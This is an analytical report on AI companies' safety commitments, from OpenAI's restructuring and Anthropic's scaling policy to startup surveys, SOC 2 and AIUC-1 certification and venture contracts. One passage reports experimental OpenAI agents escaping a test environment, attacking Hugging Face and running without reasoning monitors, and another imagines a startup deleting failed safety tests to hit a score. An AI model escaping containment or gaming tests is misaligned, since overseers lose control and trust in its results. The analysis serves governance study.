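The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the new terms. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the PBC's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change in the PBC's mission or control. Either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone.

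These terms matter because PBC status alone protects a mission only weakly. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a PBC's directors for failing to weigh its public purpose, so members of the public cannot enforce it. A majority of shareholders can also vote to give up the status. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, dropped its PBC status in 2024, and this became public only when CNBC reported it the following year. The restructured OpenAI, by contrast, needs the Foundation's written consent to change the part of its charter that states its mission.

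The restructuring also abolished OpenAI's profit cap and instead gave the Foundation about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By December 2026 the Foundation had $167 billion in assets, which made it the largest charity in the United States, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of the Foundation's wealth now depends on OpenAI's share price, even though it is supposed to put safety first.

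Critics disagree about how much control OpenAI’s nonprofit still has. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The campaign group Not For Private Gain, in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), called the outcome contrary to the charity's mission but a substantial improvement on the first proposal. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* finds the new safeguards weaker than the nonprofit's old control, at least as that control worked in theory.

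Court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, provides some evidence against Weissman's view. According to a September 2026 audit by Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that the company had never resisted. OpenAI therefore showed restraint in deployment under intense commercial pressure, at the request of a committee with the legal power to insist. Kolter gave no dates or reasons, so the delays may have been short.

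The safety committee appears to have done much less about what happened inside the company. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's experimental AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, staff patched it and resumed similar tests three days later. OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models during internal use, but the monitors that read its models' written reasoning were not running during these tests. It isn't public whether anyone told the committee, whose members are all part-time and have no known staff.

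Not For Private Gain also found that OpenAI's written policies had become weaker. Since 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has set out when a model is safe to release. In May 2026, the company published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and EU law. Only the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties in California, and it omits the older one's promise to stop development when a model reaches critical capabilities. If companies generally respond to legal liability by promising less, a startup may shorten its safety policy when an investor turns it into a binding contract.

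OpenAI had agreed to add a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, notes that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. It also criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams over about two years.

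On 16 November 2026 California sued the PBC and the Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and put growth before safety. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. The company says it has better isolated its test environments, restricted internet access and added monitoring. On the day of the suit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside research groups would begin evaluating its models and safeguards from inside the company.

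California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Counting one for every misled customer would produce a far larger sum. The court orders California is requesting could matter more than either sum, because they would make some of OpenAI's voluntary safeguards legally required.

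A private lawsuit to enforce OpenAI's founding promise failed. Elon Musk, a co-founder, sued over the company's move away from nonprofit status and sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). In May 2026 a jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a nonprofit, and the verdict did not settle whether it had.

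OpenAI left the promise to stop and assist a rival out of the new principles it published in April 2026, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June, partly because the agreement with California requires the PBC to publish it. OpenAI seems unlikely to act on the promise.

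### Anthropic: a pause commitment dropped, then a pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). In 2023 they added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors and, over time, a majority, so they can choose directors willing to accept lower profits for the sake of safety. The trustees also don't have to supervise themselves, as the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards do.

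The Trust has a weakness that the OpenAI Foundation lacks. Under a "failsafe" that Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the arrangement, argued in 2024 that the Trust might be powerless, because Anthropic hadn't disclosed how large that supermajority had to be. No attorney general supervises the Trust the way California's supervises charities, so its strength depends mainly on who owns the shares.

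Anthropic's best-known promise was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which matched levels of AI capability with safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights. If its safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, identify this commitment as central to the old policy. Anthropic enforced the policy itself, and its board could change it after consulting the Trust, which had no veto.

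Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are not "hard commitments", and grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and has outsiders review it in some circumstances.

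Anthropic has dropped the duty to pause. It didn't mention this in its announcement, but according to Firstpost, it confirmed the change to Business Insider and cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. A narrower version of the duty seems to remain. TIME reported that Anthropic would still delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

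Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the revision. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Slower laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and finished after more powerful models had come out. Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and some safeguards at higher levels might be impossible for one company alone. The research organisation RAND judged that protecting model weights from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

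In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi interprets the change as Anthropic giving up hard commitments and relying on its own judgement that a release's benefits exceed its risks. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

Unclear tests are a weak reason for dropping the pause, since Anthropic had handled them before by assuming the worst and adding the safeguards. The argument that some safeguards are impossible is stronger, because a company that promised to stop until it could resist the best-funded intelligence agencies would stop indefinitely while its rivals carried on. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it would have rivals, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it when pausing puts it at a disadvantage.

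Other parts of the policy lasted. Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against biological and chemical misuse in May 2025 and has kept improving them. It says its staff built these sooner because of the policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the first version. Anthropic also kept a limit on how its model, Claude, can be used. In February 2026 it refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its products.

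On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. Eleven days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026) reports that Amodei wants state and federal law to impose speed limits on the whole industry.

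In February, Anthropic dropped its duty to pause, and in November it paused voluntarily. This suggests that its leaders' views matter more than the text of the policy, and they can end a voluntary pause at any time. The pause may also do little by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Going public may be a harder test than any Anthropic has faced so far. Its early investors knew about the Trust and bought shares anyway, whereas public shareholders include index funds and people who have never heard of it. If the shareholders' failsafe carried over into the listed company, the Trust's survival could eventually depend on public shareholders' votes.

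### Character.AI: safeguards after the harm

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 after it declined to release a chatbot they had built. They founded Character.AI and opened its product to the public in September 2022. Users could talk for hours with invented characters or imitations of real people.

The company had some safeguards at the start. Each chat carried a notice that the characters made everything up, and the company tried to filter out sexual content. It set a minimum age of 13 in the United States and 16 in Europe, but relied on users to give their real age. In October 2024, two years after the launch, Kevin Roose of The New York Times found no parental controls and no safety features specifically for minors.

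That month Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become deeply attached to one of its characters. Character.AI announced new protections the same week, including a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they mentioned self-harm. It introduced a separate model for teenagers that December. In November 2025, after more lawsuits and inquiries from regulators, it barred under-18s from open-ended chat. A small company could have afforded the pop-up at launch, and the age limit would have been easier to introduce then too, before teenagers made up part of its audience.

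Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to Futurism. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval, or about 3% of the company's $1 billion valuation in its 2023 funding round. The lawsuits may not fully explain this decline, since the founders had returned to Google in 2024 and the company had shut out some of its keenest users.

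In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire its founders. Investors reportedly received about two and a half times what they had paid the year before. The early investors, who were best placed to insist on safeguards at the start, had therefore already profited when the consequences of going without them became public.

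### Comparing what lasted

| Commitment | Who could enforce it at first | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | Google, which owned DeepMind | Google never named its members |
| Google's weapons pledge (2018) | Google | Dropped in 2025 |
| OpenAI's nonprofit control (2015) | State attorneys general | Kept in a weaker form |
| OpenAI's promise to stop and assist (2018) | OpenAI | Still in the Charter, missing from newer principles |
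| OpenAI's profit cap (2019) | The nonprofit's board | Dropped in 2025 |
| Anthropic's safeguards against misuse (2023) | Anthropic | Kept for current models |
| Anthropic's duty to pause (2023) | Anthropic | Dropped in 2026 |

Most promises of evaluation and security remain in writing, but the companies have dropped several promises of restraint. This fits the earlier prediction that restraint is the hardest practice to build in. Google and Anthropic both cited competition when they dropped such promises. The Hugging Face attack shows that a written policy doesn't guarantee safe practice, since OpenAI had policies on testing and monitoring and still ran dangerous tests without its monitors.

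Legal form helped most where it gave an outsider the right to intervene. OpenAI's managers had to give up their plan to end the nonprofit's control because two state officials could object. DeepMind had no such outsider after the sale. Anthropic's PBC status and Trust didn't prevent the February revision, though the trustees may have agreed with it. Legal form also can't keep staff who want to leave, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023.

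Staff pressure has not consistently protected safety commitments. Google's employees persuaded the company to make its weapons pledge in 2018 but couldn't stop it from dropping the pledge in 2025, when it had more to gain from military contracts and its rivals were willing to take them. OpenAI's employees had enormous power for a few days and used it to bring back their chief executive. Staff seem able to protect a commitment if most of them care about it more than about the company's growth, which probably becomes less likely as more of their pay comes in shares.

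At Character.AI, nearly all the pressure for safety came from bereaved parents, journalists and regulators outside the company. That pressure changed the product only after people had been hurt.

### Why these histories don't settle the question

The three companies that made formal safety promises each dropped or weakened at least one. But the four companies here are not a random sample, because they are famous for growing or for failing spectacularly. A startup that kept every safety promise and quietly ran out of money would not appear here, nor would one that broke its promises without anyone noticing. Even in a random sample, three out of three would be compatible with a true rate as low as 29% among companies that make such promises, since that rate would produce this result about 2.5% of the time (0.29³ ≈ 0.025).

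The four companies also aren't independent cases. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI and designed their company partly in response to what they saw there. Character.AI's founders came from Google and later returned to it. All four companies faced the same competition for chips, researchers and customers, so a less competitive market might have produced a different result at each.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without these commitments either. Without a nonprofit in charge, OpenAI might have released the two models that its safety committee delayed, or ordinary managers might have delayed them anyway. Without a scaling policy, Anthropic might have built its filters a year later, or at the same time because customers wanted them.

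The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their safety commitments and had enough bargaining power to get investors or a buyer to accept them. But an accelerator or seed investor backing a company like Wrenfield would usually be asking for commitments from founders who care more about finding customers. If commitments that founders chose freely did not hold up under competition, those accepted in exchange for funding could well be weaker. However, a rule that every laboratory customer must prove its identity would be far less of a burden on Wrenfield than an indefinite pause would be on Anthropic, and it may be easier to keep.

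## What young AI companies do about safety now, and what prompts it

There is little public record of how ordinary AI startups handle safety, so the evidence comes mainly from surveys and interviews, and the best of it is several years old. For *Ethical AI Development* (2022), Bessen, Impink and Seamans surveyed startups between January and March 2021, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. They contacted 3,790 companies around the world, most of them from the business database Crunchbase, and 225 (6%) replied. The companies that replied were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, though almost half had fewer than 11.

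In the researchers' summary figures, which cover 160 of these companies, 58% said they had a set of ethical AI principles. Of the 160, 23% had turned down business because of their principles, 21% had stopped using some training data and 7% had dismissed an employee. Only the 93 companies with principles answered the questions about these consequences. Among those 93, 40% had turned down business and 35% had stopped using some data.

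This is surprising restraint for such small companies. But founders were reporting their own conduct, a single refusal counted as much as a standing rule, and some companies might have refused the business anyway. In 2021, "ethical AI" mostly meant avoiding bias and protecting privacy, and the ethics questions covered matters like diversity in training data rather than dangerous abilities. Companies with principles were more likely than the others to encrypt data and log who had access to it, but about as likely to rely on passwords and contracts.

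### Which startups had principles

Bessen and colleagues estimated that startups that shared data with another technology company were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles, after adjusting for size, location and the kinds of company that tended to reply. Startups with experience of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, were about 24 points more likely to have them, after the same adjustments.

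The researchers suggest that large technology companies may prefer partners with principles, to limit their own liability, or may pass on their norms through accelerators and cloud services. That would be encouraging for efforts to reach startups through their suppliers, but the survey question was about "other technology firms", which needn't be large. *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024) presents a later wave of the survey, in which 48% of startups shared data with some technology company but only 15% with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

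Funding looks less encouraging. Startups with money from a Series A or later round were about 25 points less likely to have principles. The researchers then ran a second model, which also included whether a startup had raised any money before the end of 2019. In that model, early funding went with a fall of 47 points, later-round funding with a fall of 6, and having both with a rise of 37. A startup with both kinds of funding therefore compares with a startup that had neither as follows:

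−47 − 6 + 37 = −16 percentage points

In their abstract, the researchers report only the favourable half of the result, that startups with institutional funding beyond the seed stage are more likely to have principles. In their figures, the positive interaction only partly offsets the falls, is imprecise, and may rest on very few companies. The summary table puts 11% of the sample, or about 18 companies, in the later-round group, although the text gives 24%. The survey doesn't show that venture investors discourage principles, but it also isn't good evidence that they were introducing them.

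The survey also doesn't show that privacy law or sharing data with a technology company caused any startup to adopt principles, and the researchers don't claim that it does. They surveyed each company only once, so they can't tell whether the principles came first. A technology company might choose data-sharing partners that already have principles. A startup counted as having GDPR experience if it had created a job, moved resources or deleted data to comply, and a founder careful enough to do that may well write principles too. The models for data-sharing and GDPR experience each explained only about 3% of the variation between companies, and the 94% of startups that didn't reply may be quite different from those that did.

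Startups that shared data were also 23 percentage points more likely to have turned down business over their principles. Part of this gap arises because only companies with principles could report refusing business over them in the survey. If data-sharing raised the share of companies with principles by 23 points, and 40% of companies with principles had refused business, the gap would be about 9 points (0.23 × 0.40 ≈ 0.09) even if data-sharing made no company more willing to refuse.

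In the later wave, 376 of 4,593 companies responded (8%), and 59% of those had principles, almost the same share as before. Impink found that having principles was unrelated to raising more money afterwards, but that startups that took costly actions, such as turning down business or dropping data, tended to raise more follow-on funding. Investors may have seen those actions as a sign of quality. Or startups with plenty of customers may have been both more able to turn one down and more attractive to investors anyway. The findings give no sign that mild restraint deters investors.

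### How founders described the pressure

Winecoff and Watkins (2022), in *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 23 entrepreneurs at 20 early-stage American companies. Many cared about careful testing but found that investors and customers either couldn't judge it or weren't interested. Two said that when they presented the science behind their product, investors dismissed it as a school or science "project".

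One entrepreneur said outsiders expected an accuracy figure of at least 90%. If a model fell short, the company could count an answer as correct when it appeared among the model's top five guesses instead of its top three, which raises the figure without improving the model. Another entrepreneur trained his model on more varied data so that it would work better on new cases, but his results then looked worse than those of competitors who used more uniform data.

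An investor who asks for a test score could easily create the same problem for safety. Suppose Wrenfield's software passes 180 of its 200 test requests and an investor wants 95%. Wrenfield could spend a month improving the software, or it could delete 11 of the tests it fails, since 180 out of 189 is just over 95%. The investor couldn't tell which it had done without reading the tests.

The entrepreneurs did have some room to resist. One had refused requests from clients and was looking for investors who would accept losing sales for the sake of shared values. Several avoided venture capital because they expected it to impose unsuitable timelines or goals, and some raised money from many small investors who would have little control. Another said investors were so keen on AI that "they find you". This supports the earlier point that a promising team can avoid an investor's conditions, though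 these founders used that freedom to protect their own standards.

Entrepreneurs had mixed views on regulation. Most of those who discussed privacy law supported it. Those building medical products mostly found approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) slow and expensive, and some looked for loopholes. The burden contributed to one company's decision to abandon AI products that its founder believed could save lives. But buyers who can't assess a model often trust someone who seems able to, and another entrepreneur said customers responded better to FDA approval than to statistics.

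Winecoff and Watkins recruited volunteers, partly through their own contacts, so their interviews show how these pressures work but not how common they are. The interviews also took place before most startups built on large general-purpose models.

### Evidence from 2024 to 2026

There seems to be no recent survey of how many young AI companies test for dangerous abilities, secure their systems properly or have a plan for incidents. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) comes closest, with a survey in August and September 2024 of 414 people in 43 countries who worked on AI or studied it. Those in government and mid-sized companies described stronger ethical frameworks than those in smaller organisations. Security and privacy staff concentrated on traditional measures such as encryption and access control. The survey recruited individuals through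 a paid survey platform and online forums, so its results can't show what share of startups follow any given practice.

The most direct evidence from 2026 is journalism. In September, AI safety dominated discussion in the industry after the Hugging Face attack and public warnings from a researcher who had briefly worked at Anthropic. *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* (Dotan, Weber et al., 2026) reported that the founders interviewed that week saw AI safety mainly as a cybersecurity problem. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, said someone could now exploit a vulnerability within a few hours. Modal was using AI models to find its own weaknesses, partly replacing expensive outside consultants. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant startup Town, said continuous security monitoring had not been worth it before but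 now was.

The founders' reasoning is plausible and probably applies widely, because attacks have become a more immediate danger just as defence has become cheaper, though a few founders in one newsletter can't represent thousands of companies. Continuous monitoring also helps with incident response, since a company can't respond to a break-in it hasn't noticed. The same reasoning gives companies less motive for evaluation and deployment restraint. Stolen credentials would harm Wrenfield straight away, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous order would fall on other people.

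### Customers who ask for proof

Customers can make a sale depend on a startup's safety practices. Suppose a drug company wants to pay Wrenfield $500,000 a year. Its purchasing department sends a long security questionnaire and asks for a SOC 2 report, in which a licensed accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over customer data. Wrenfield might need several months and tens of thousands of dollars to get one, which is easy to justify for a contract of this size.

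According to *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026), Scytale, which sells compliance software, used billboards and a truck during New York Tech Week in June 2026 to tell founders that they were losing deals because they lacked a SOC 2 report. Scytale profits if founders believe this, but accountants with no software to sell also say that many clients want a report because a business partner's contract requires one (*Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, Journal of Accountancy, February 2026).

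Customers can influence a startup for longer than seed investors, who lose most of their leverage once they have invested. A company needs a new SOC 2 examination every year as its systems change, and a customer can ask for the latest report whenever the contract comes up for renewal. These repeated checks could keep a practice going after the founders leave. But a startup may have no large customers in its first year or two, and one that sells to consumers may never have any.

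Some large customers also check the AI itself. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that promotes startups to job seekers, a startup selling AI customer support to very large companies faces custom tests, outside red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave), legal review and sign-off by the customer's security team. Each customer may want something different, and a ten-person company can't easily run a new set of tests for every sale.

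### A standard for AI agents, tied to insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, wants to replace these separate demands with a single standard, AIUC-1. The company describes it as "SOC-2 for AI agents" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The standard draws on the US government's voluntary AI risk framework, the EU AI Act and a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

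Fin, which holds the AIUC-1 certificate, describes the process in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification*. The applicant gathers evidence about its practices and fixes any gaps. Testers then look for invented answers, unsafe use of tools and weakness against deliberate attacks. An applicant that passes receives an audit report, a certificate and a badge for its sales material. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in a public registry, says the red-teaming takes place every quarter. For Wrenfield, unsafe use of tools would include ordering a hazardous chemical without a person's approval, so AIUC-1 is much closer to an evaluation than SOC 2 is.

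AIUC also sells insurance against failures by AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require particular precautions for certification. The voice AI company ElevenLabs says its certificate allowed "leading insurers" to offer it AI-specific cover for the first time (Insurtech Insights, *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*). ElevenLabs had just raised $500 million, so its experience is weak evidence that a ten-person company could afford the process or would bother with it.

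AIUC has an obvious conflict of interest. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance, although separate accredited auditors collect the evidence and write the reports. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies, whose fees from the companies they rated contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if agents they had certified caused losses. That incentive is real, but only up to the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $5 million, the insurer has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 million disaster than a $5 million one.

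In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which sets the standards for SOC 2, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA's name will probably lead more customers to ask for such a certificate, but it doesn't by itself remove the conflict.

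Customers can also require a startup to carry ordinary insurance. The drug company's contract might require Wrenfield to hold $5 million of liability cover. If Wrenfield's insurer excludes losses caused by AI, the policy won't pay for the accident the customer is most worried about, and the customer may insist on separate cover. A new insurer could then ask for test results before setting a price.

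An insurance exclusion for AI gives a company only limited reason, on its own, to be careful. Wrenfield would have no AI cover however well it tested, and with $3 million in the bank it couldn't pay a $20 million judgment anyway. Conditional cover gives it more reason to test, because testing can earn it a lower premium or a higher limit.

*Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in July that conventional policies were never built for AI agents and that disputes over them might already be forming. In September, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the insurer CFC had instead added explicit AI cover to its intellectual property insurance, as part of a wider rollout. It isn't clear which approach will prevail, and neither report yet shows that insurers have changed how small AI companies test or release their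 products.

### Reports without real checks

A startup that needs a SOC 2 report to close a sale has a reason to find the quickest one. Dozens of software companies sell tools for getting one, and some promise results within weeks or even hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't sign the reports, so some refer clients to networks of accountants who can. The accountants interviewed in Journal of Accountancy's February article fear this encourages a few small firms to sign huge numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien, of the compliance firm Schellman, said any five reports from such a provider would be the same apart from the client's logo.

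The most prominent accusations concern Delve, a compliance startup that went through Y Combinator, the best-known accelerator, and reached a valuation of $300 million. According to Analytics Drift, an anonymous writer alleged in March 2026 that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports produced through Delve were 99.8% identical. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* relays further allegations that Delve fabricated evidence of security controls and used unaccredited firms overseas. Delve disputes the claims and says the similarities come from standard industry templates. Y Combinator and Delve parted ways in April.

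Shared wording isn't proof of fraud, since honest reports also use a lot of standard text. But whatever happened at Delve, there is a wider problem. In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, said the biggest problem the AICPA had seen was software companies allegedly promising favourable opinions and drafting boilerplate reports, which accountants signed without doing any of the work. She agreed that most SOC 2 reports are done properly. The AICPA has an interest in defending accountants against software companies, but here it was also admitting to misconduct by accountants.

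The AICPA has since tightened its peer reviews, in which accountants inspect one another's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* says that reviewers who see warning signs may now compare about five of a firm's reports. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical across them, the work does not meet professional standards. From June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact review leaders early in the process. These changes should catch careless firms that take part in peer review, but not people who falsely claim to be accountants.

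Customers could do some of this checking themselves. Jackson Lewis' *The Delve Scandal* (2026), a law firm's note on the case, argues that they can't treat a SOC 2 report as a formality. The accountants suggest asking who did the examination, how they chose what to sample, and whether the tests fit the company's risks. Security staff seem to share the concern. Fadilpašić's *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (2026) covers a survey in which most managers thought fast programmes increased risk, although this measures their opinion rather than the number of break-ins.

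Even a genuine SOC 2 report is limited in scope. Pawlicki stresses that it is an accountant's opinion on particular controls, not a certificate. It gives the same level of assurance as a financial audit and may cover one or more of security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Two companies with the same badge may therefore have had quite different examinations.

A good SOC 2 report could show the drug company that Wrenfield's staff used their login keys and that departing employees lost their access, but not whether the software refuses to order the ingredients of a toxin. If Wrenfield listed its 200 test requests as a control, the accountant could confirm that an engineer ran them before each update, without judging whether they were the right tests. The AICPA is taking comments until mid-January on changes to its SOC 2 criteria, and KPMG expects the new version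 to cover AI.

A customer would learn more about how the software behaves from an AIUC-1 certificate, but only for the version that the testers saw. If Wrenfield released an update every week, about 12 of every 13 would go out without a new outside test. Passing those tests also wouldn't oblige Wrenfield to turn away a laboratory whose identity it couldn't confirm, unless the standard or a customer's contract required it.

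## What venture investors can require, and what their returns reward

Customers can ask a startup for proof of its safety practices only once it has something to sell. Venture investors arrive earlier and have more influence, through the investment contract, often a board seat, and the decision whether to fund the next stage of growth. They could use all three to require evaluation, security or restraint in deployment. Whether they would want to do so depends on how they make money, and most of a venture fund's profit comes from one or two very large successes.

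### From selection to the signed contract

An investor's first tool is to refuse funding. Before the Series A, the lead investor could turn Wrenfield down for having no test plan, and would lose only the chance to own part of a good company. If founders know that a firm always asks for a test plan, some will write one before the first meeting. But a founder who doesn't want to write one can go to another firm, so one investor who requires a plan may end up with a careful portfolio without making the rest of the market safer.

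Lawyers for a startup and its investors often start from the *Model Legal Documents*, templates published by the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the American industry's trade body. Warranties usually go in the stock purchase agreement, covenants in the investors' rights agreement, vetoes in the certificate of incorporation, and board seats in the voting agreement.

A warranty is a contractual statement that something about the company is true at signing. Wrenfield would typically warrant that it owns its software and that nobody is suing it. If a warranty is false, the investors can claim damages, but only from a company they partly own and have just paid to grow. So a warranty is probably most useful before signing, when the founders have to check whether it is true. It also doesn't require the company to keep up a practice. A warranty that Wrenfield ran its 200 test requests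 in March doesn't oblige it to run them in April.

A covenant is a promise about what happens after signing, so it could oblige Wrenfield to run the tests before every update. That makes it a better fit for evaluation and security. But the investors who can enforce a covenant can also waive it. Companies usually renegotiate these contracts at each round, so a Series B investor who thinks the tests slow Wrenfield down could ask to drop it.

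### How control shifts from seed to Series B

A company's board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves large spending and decides whether to sell the company. To find out who controls startup boards, Ewens and Malenko (2025), in *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, reconstructed the board membership of 7,780 American startups that raised venture capital between 2002 and 2017. They combined a commercial database with the forms companies file with the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately, then classified many of the directors by hand.

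After the first venture round, the median board had two executives and one investor. After the second, it had two executives, two investors and an independent director, someone who neither works for the company nor is affiliated with any of its investors. The table assumes Wrenfield has these typical boards. The share figures in the table are invented and treat the SAFEs as already converted to shares. After the seed round, the accelerator and the SAFE investors together hold 20% of the company and staff hold 10%. Wrenfield then sells 20% in the Series A and another 20% in the Series B.

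| After | Founders' shares | Staff's shares | Outside investors' shares | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed round | 70% | 10% | 20% | Two founders |
| Series A | 56% | 8% | 36% | Two founders, one investor |
| Series B | 45% | 6% | 49% | Two founders, two investors, one independent |

Each round that sells 20% of the company cuts the earlier owners' stakes by a fifth, so the founders' share falls from 70% to 56% and then to about 45%. At the Series B they lose their majority of both the shares and the board. If the two investors then wanted to hold back a launch and the founders didn't, the independent director would decide. About a quarter of the independent directors in Ewens and Malenko's data were former founders, and these tended to join early. The director with the deciding vote may therefore be an experienced company builder who knows little about toxins.

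Many boards differ from the median. After the first round, executives controlled 48% of boards, investors controlled 20%, and neither side controlled the remaining 32%. By the fourth round, investors controlled more than 60%. An investor who hopes to impose a safety practice through the board may have to wait several years, by which time the company will have formed its habits.

The contracts can be much more elaborate. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments in 119 companies, which 14 venture firms supplied. Most dated from 1996 to early 1999. Investors negotiated separately over profits, votes, board seats and what each side would get if the company failed. After a first venture round, investors held a majority of board seats in only 12% of cases. They held a majority of shareholder votes in 41%, which would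 rise to 61% if managers missed their targets or left before earning all their shares.

Investors were therefore used to contracts that gave them more power when a company did badly, though the trigger was almost always financial. In 18% of the financings, they would gain extra control of the board if the company did badly enough. Ewens and Malenko point out that nearly all of these clauses depended on the company failing to pay a dividend or to buy back the investors' shares. None of the 213 contracts tied board control to a non-financial measure of performance. The nearest precedent for a safety clause is a contract that gave investors a board majority if the company didn't recruit a chief executive within nine months, and a lawyer could write the same clause about a head of security.

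The researchers already knew the 14 firms, which were probably better than average. The contracts are therefore better evidence of what skilled investors could negotiate in the 1990s than of what ordinary investors negotiate today.

Investors also negotiate protective provisions, which are vetoes over listed decisions such as selling the company below a certain price. An investor with a veto can stop Wrenfield from doing something but can't make it hire a tester, so vetoes are useless for evaluation and security. A veto over new uses of the software would suit deployment restraint well, but the usual lists cover share sales, mergers and debts, and few founders would want to ask a shareholder's permission to release a product.

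Even a board majority gives investors only coarse control over day-to-day safety. Wrenfield releases an update every week and its board might meet every two months, so the chief executive would make eight or nine releases between meetings. The board can set a policy and, if a director knows enough to do so, ask whether the company followed it.

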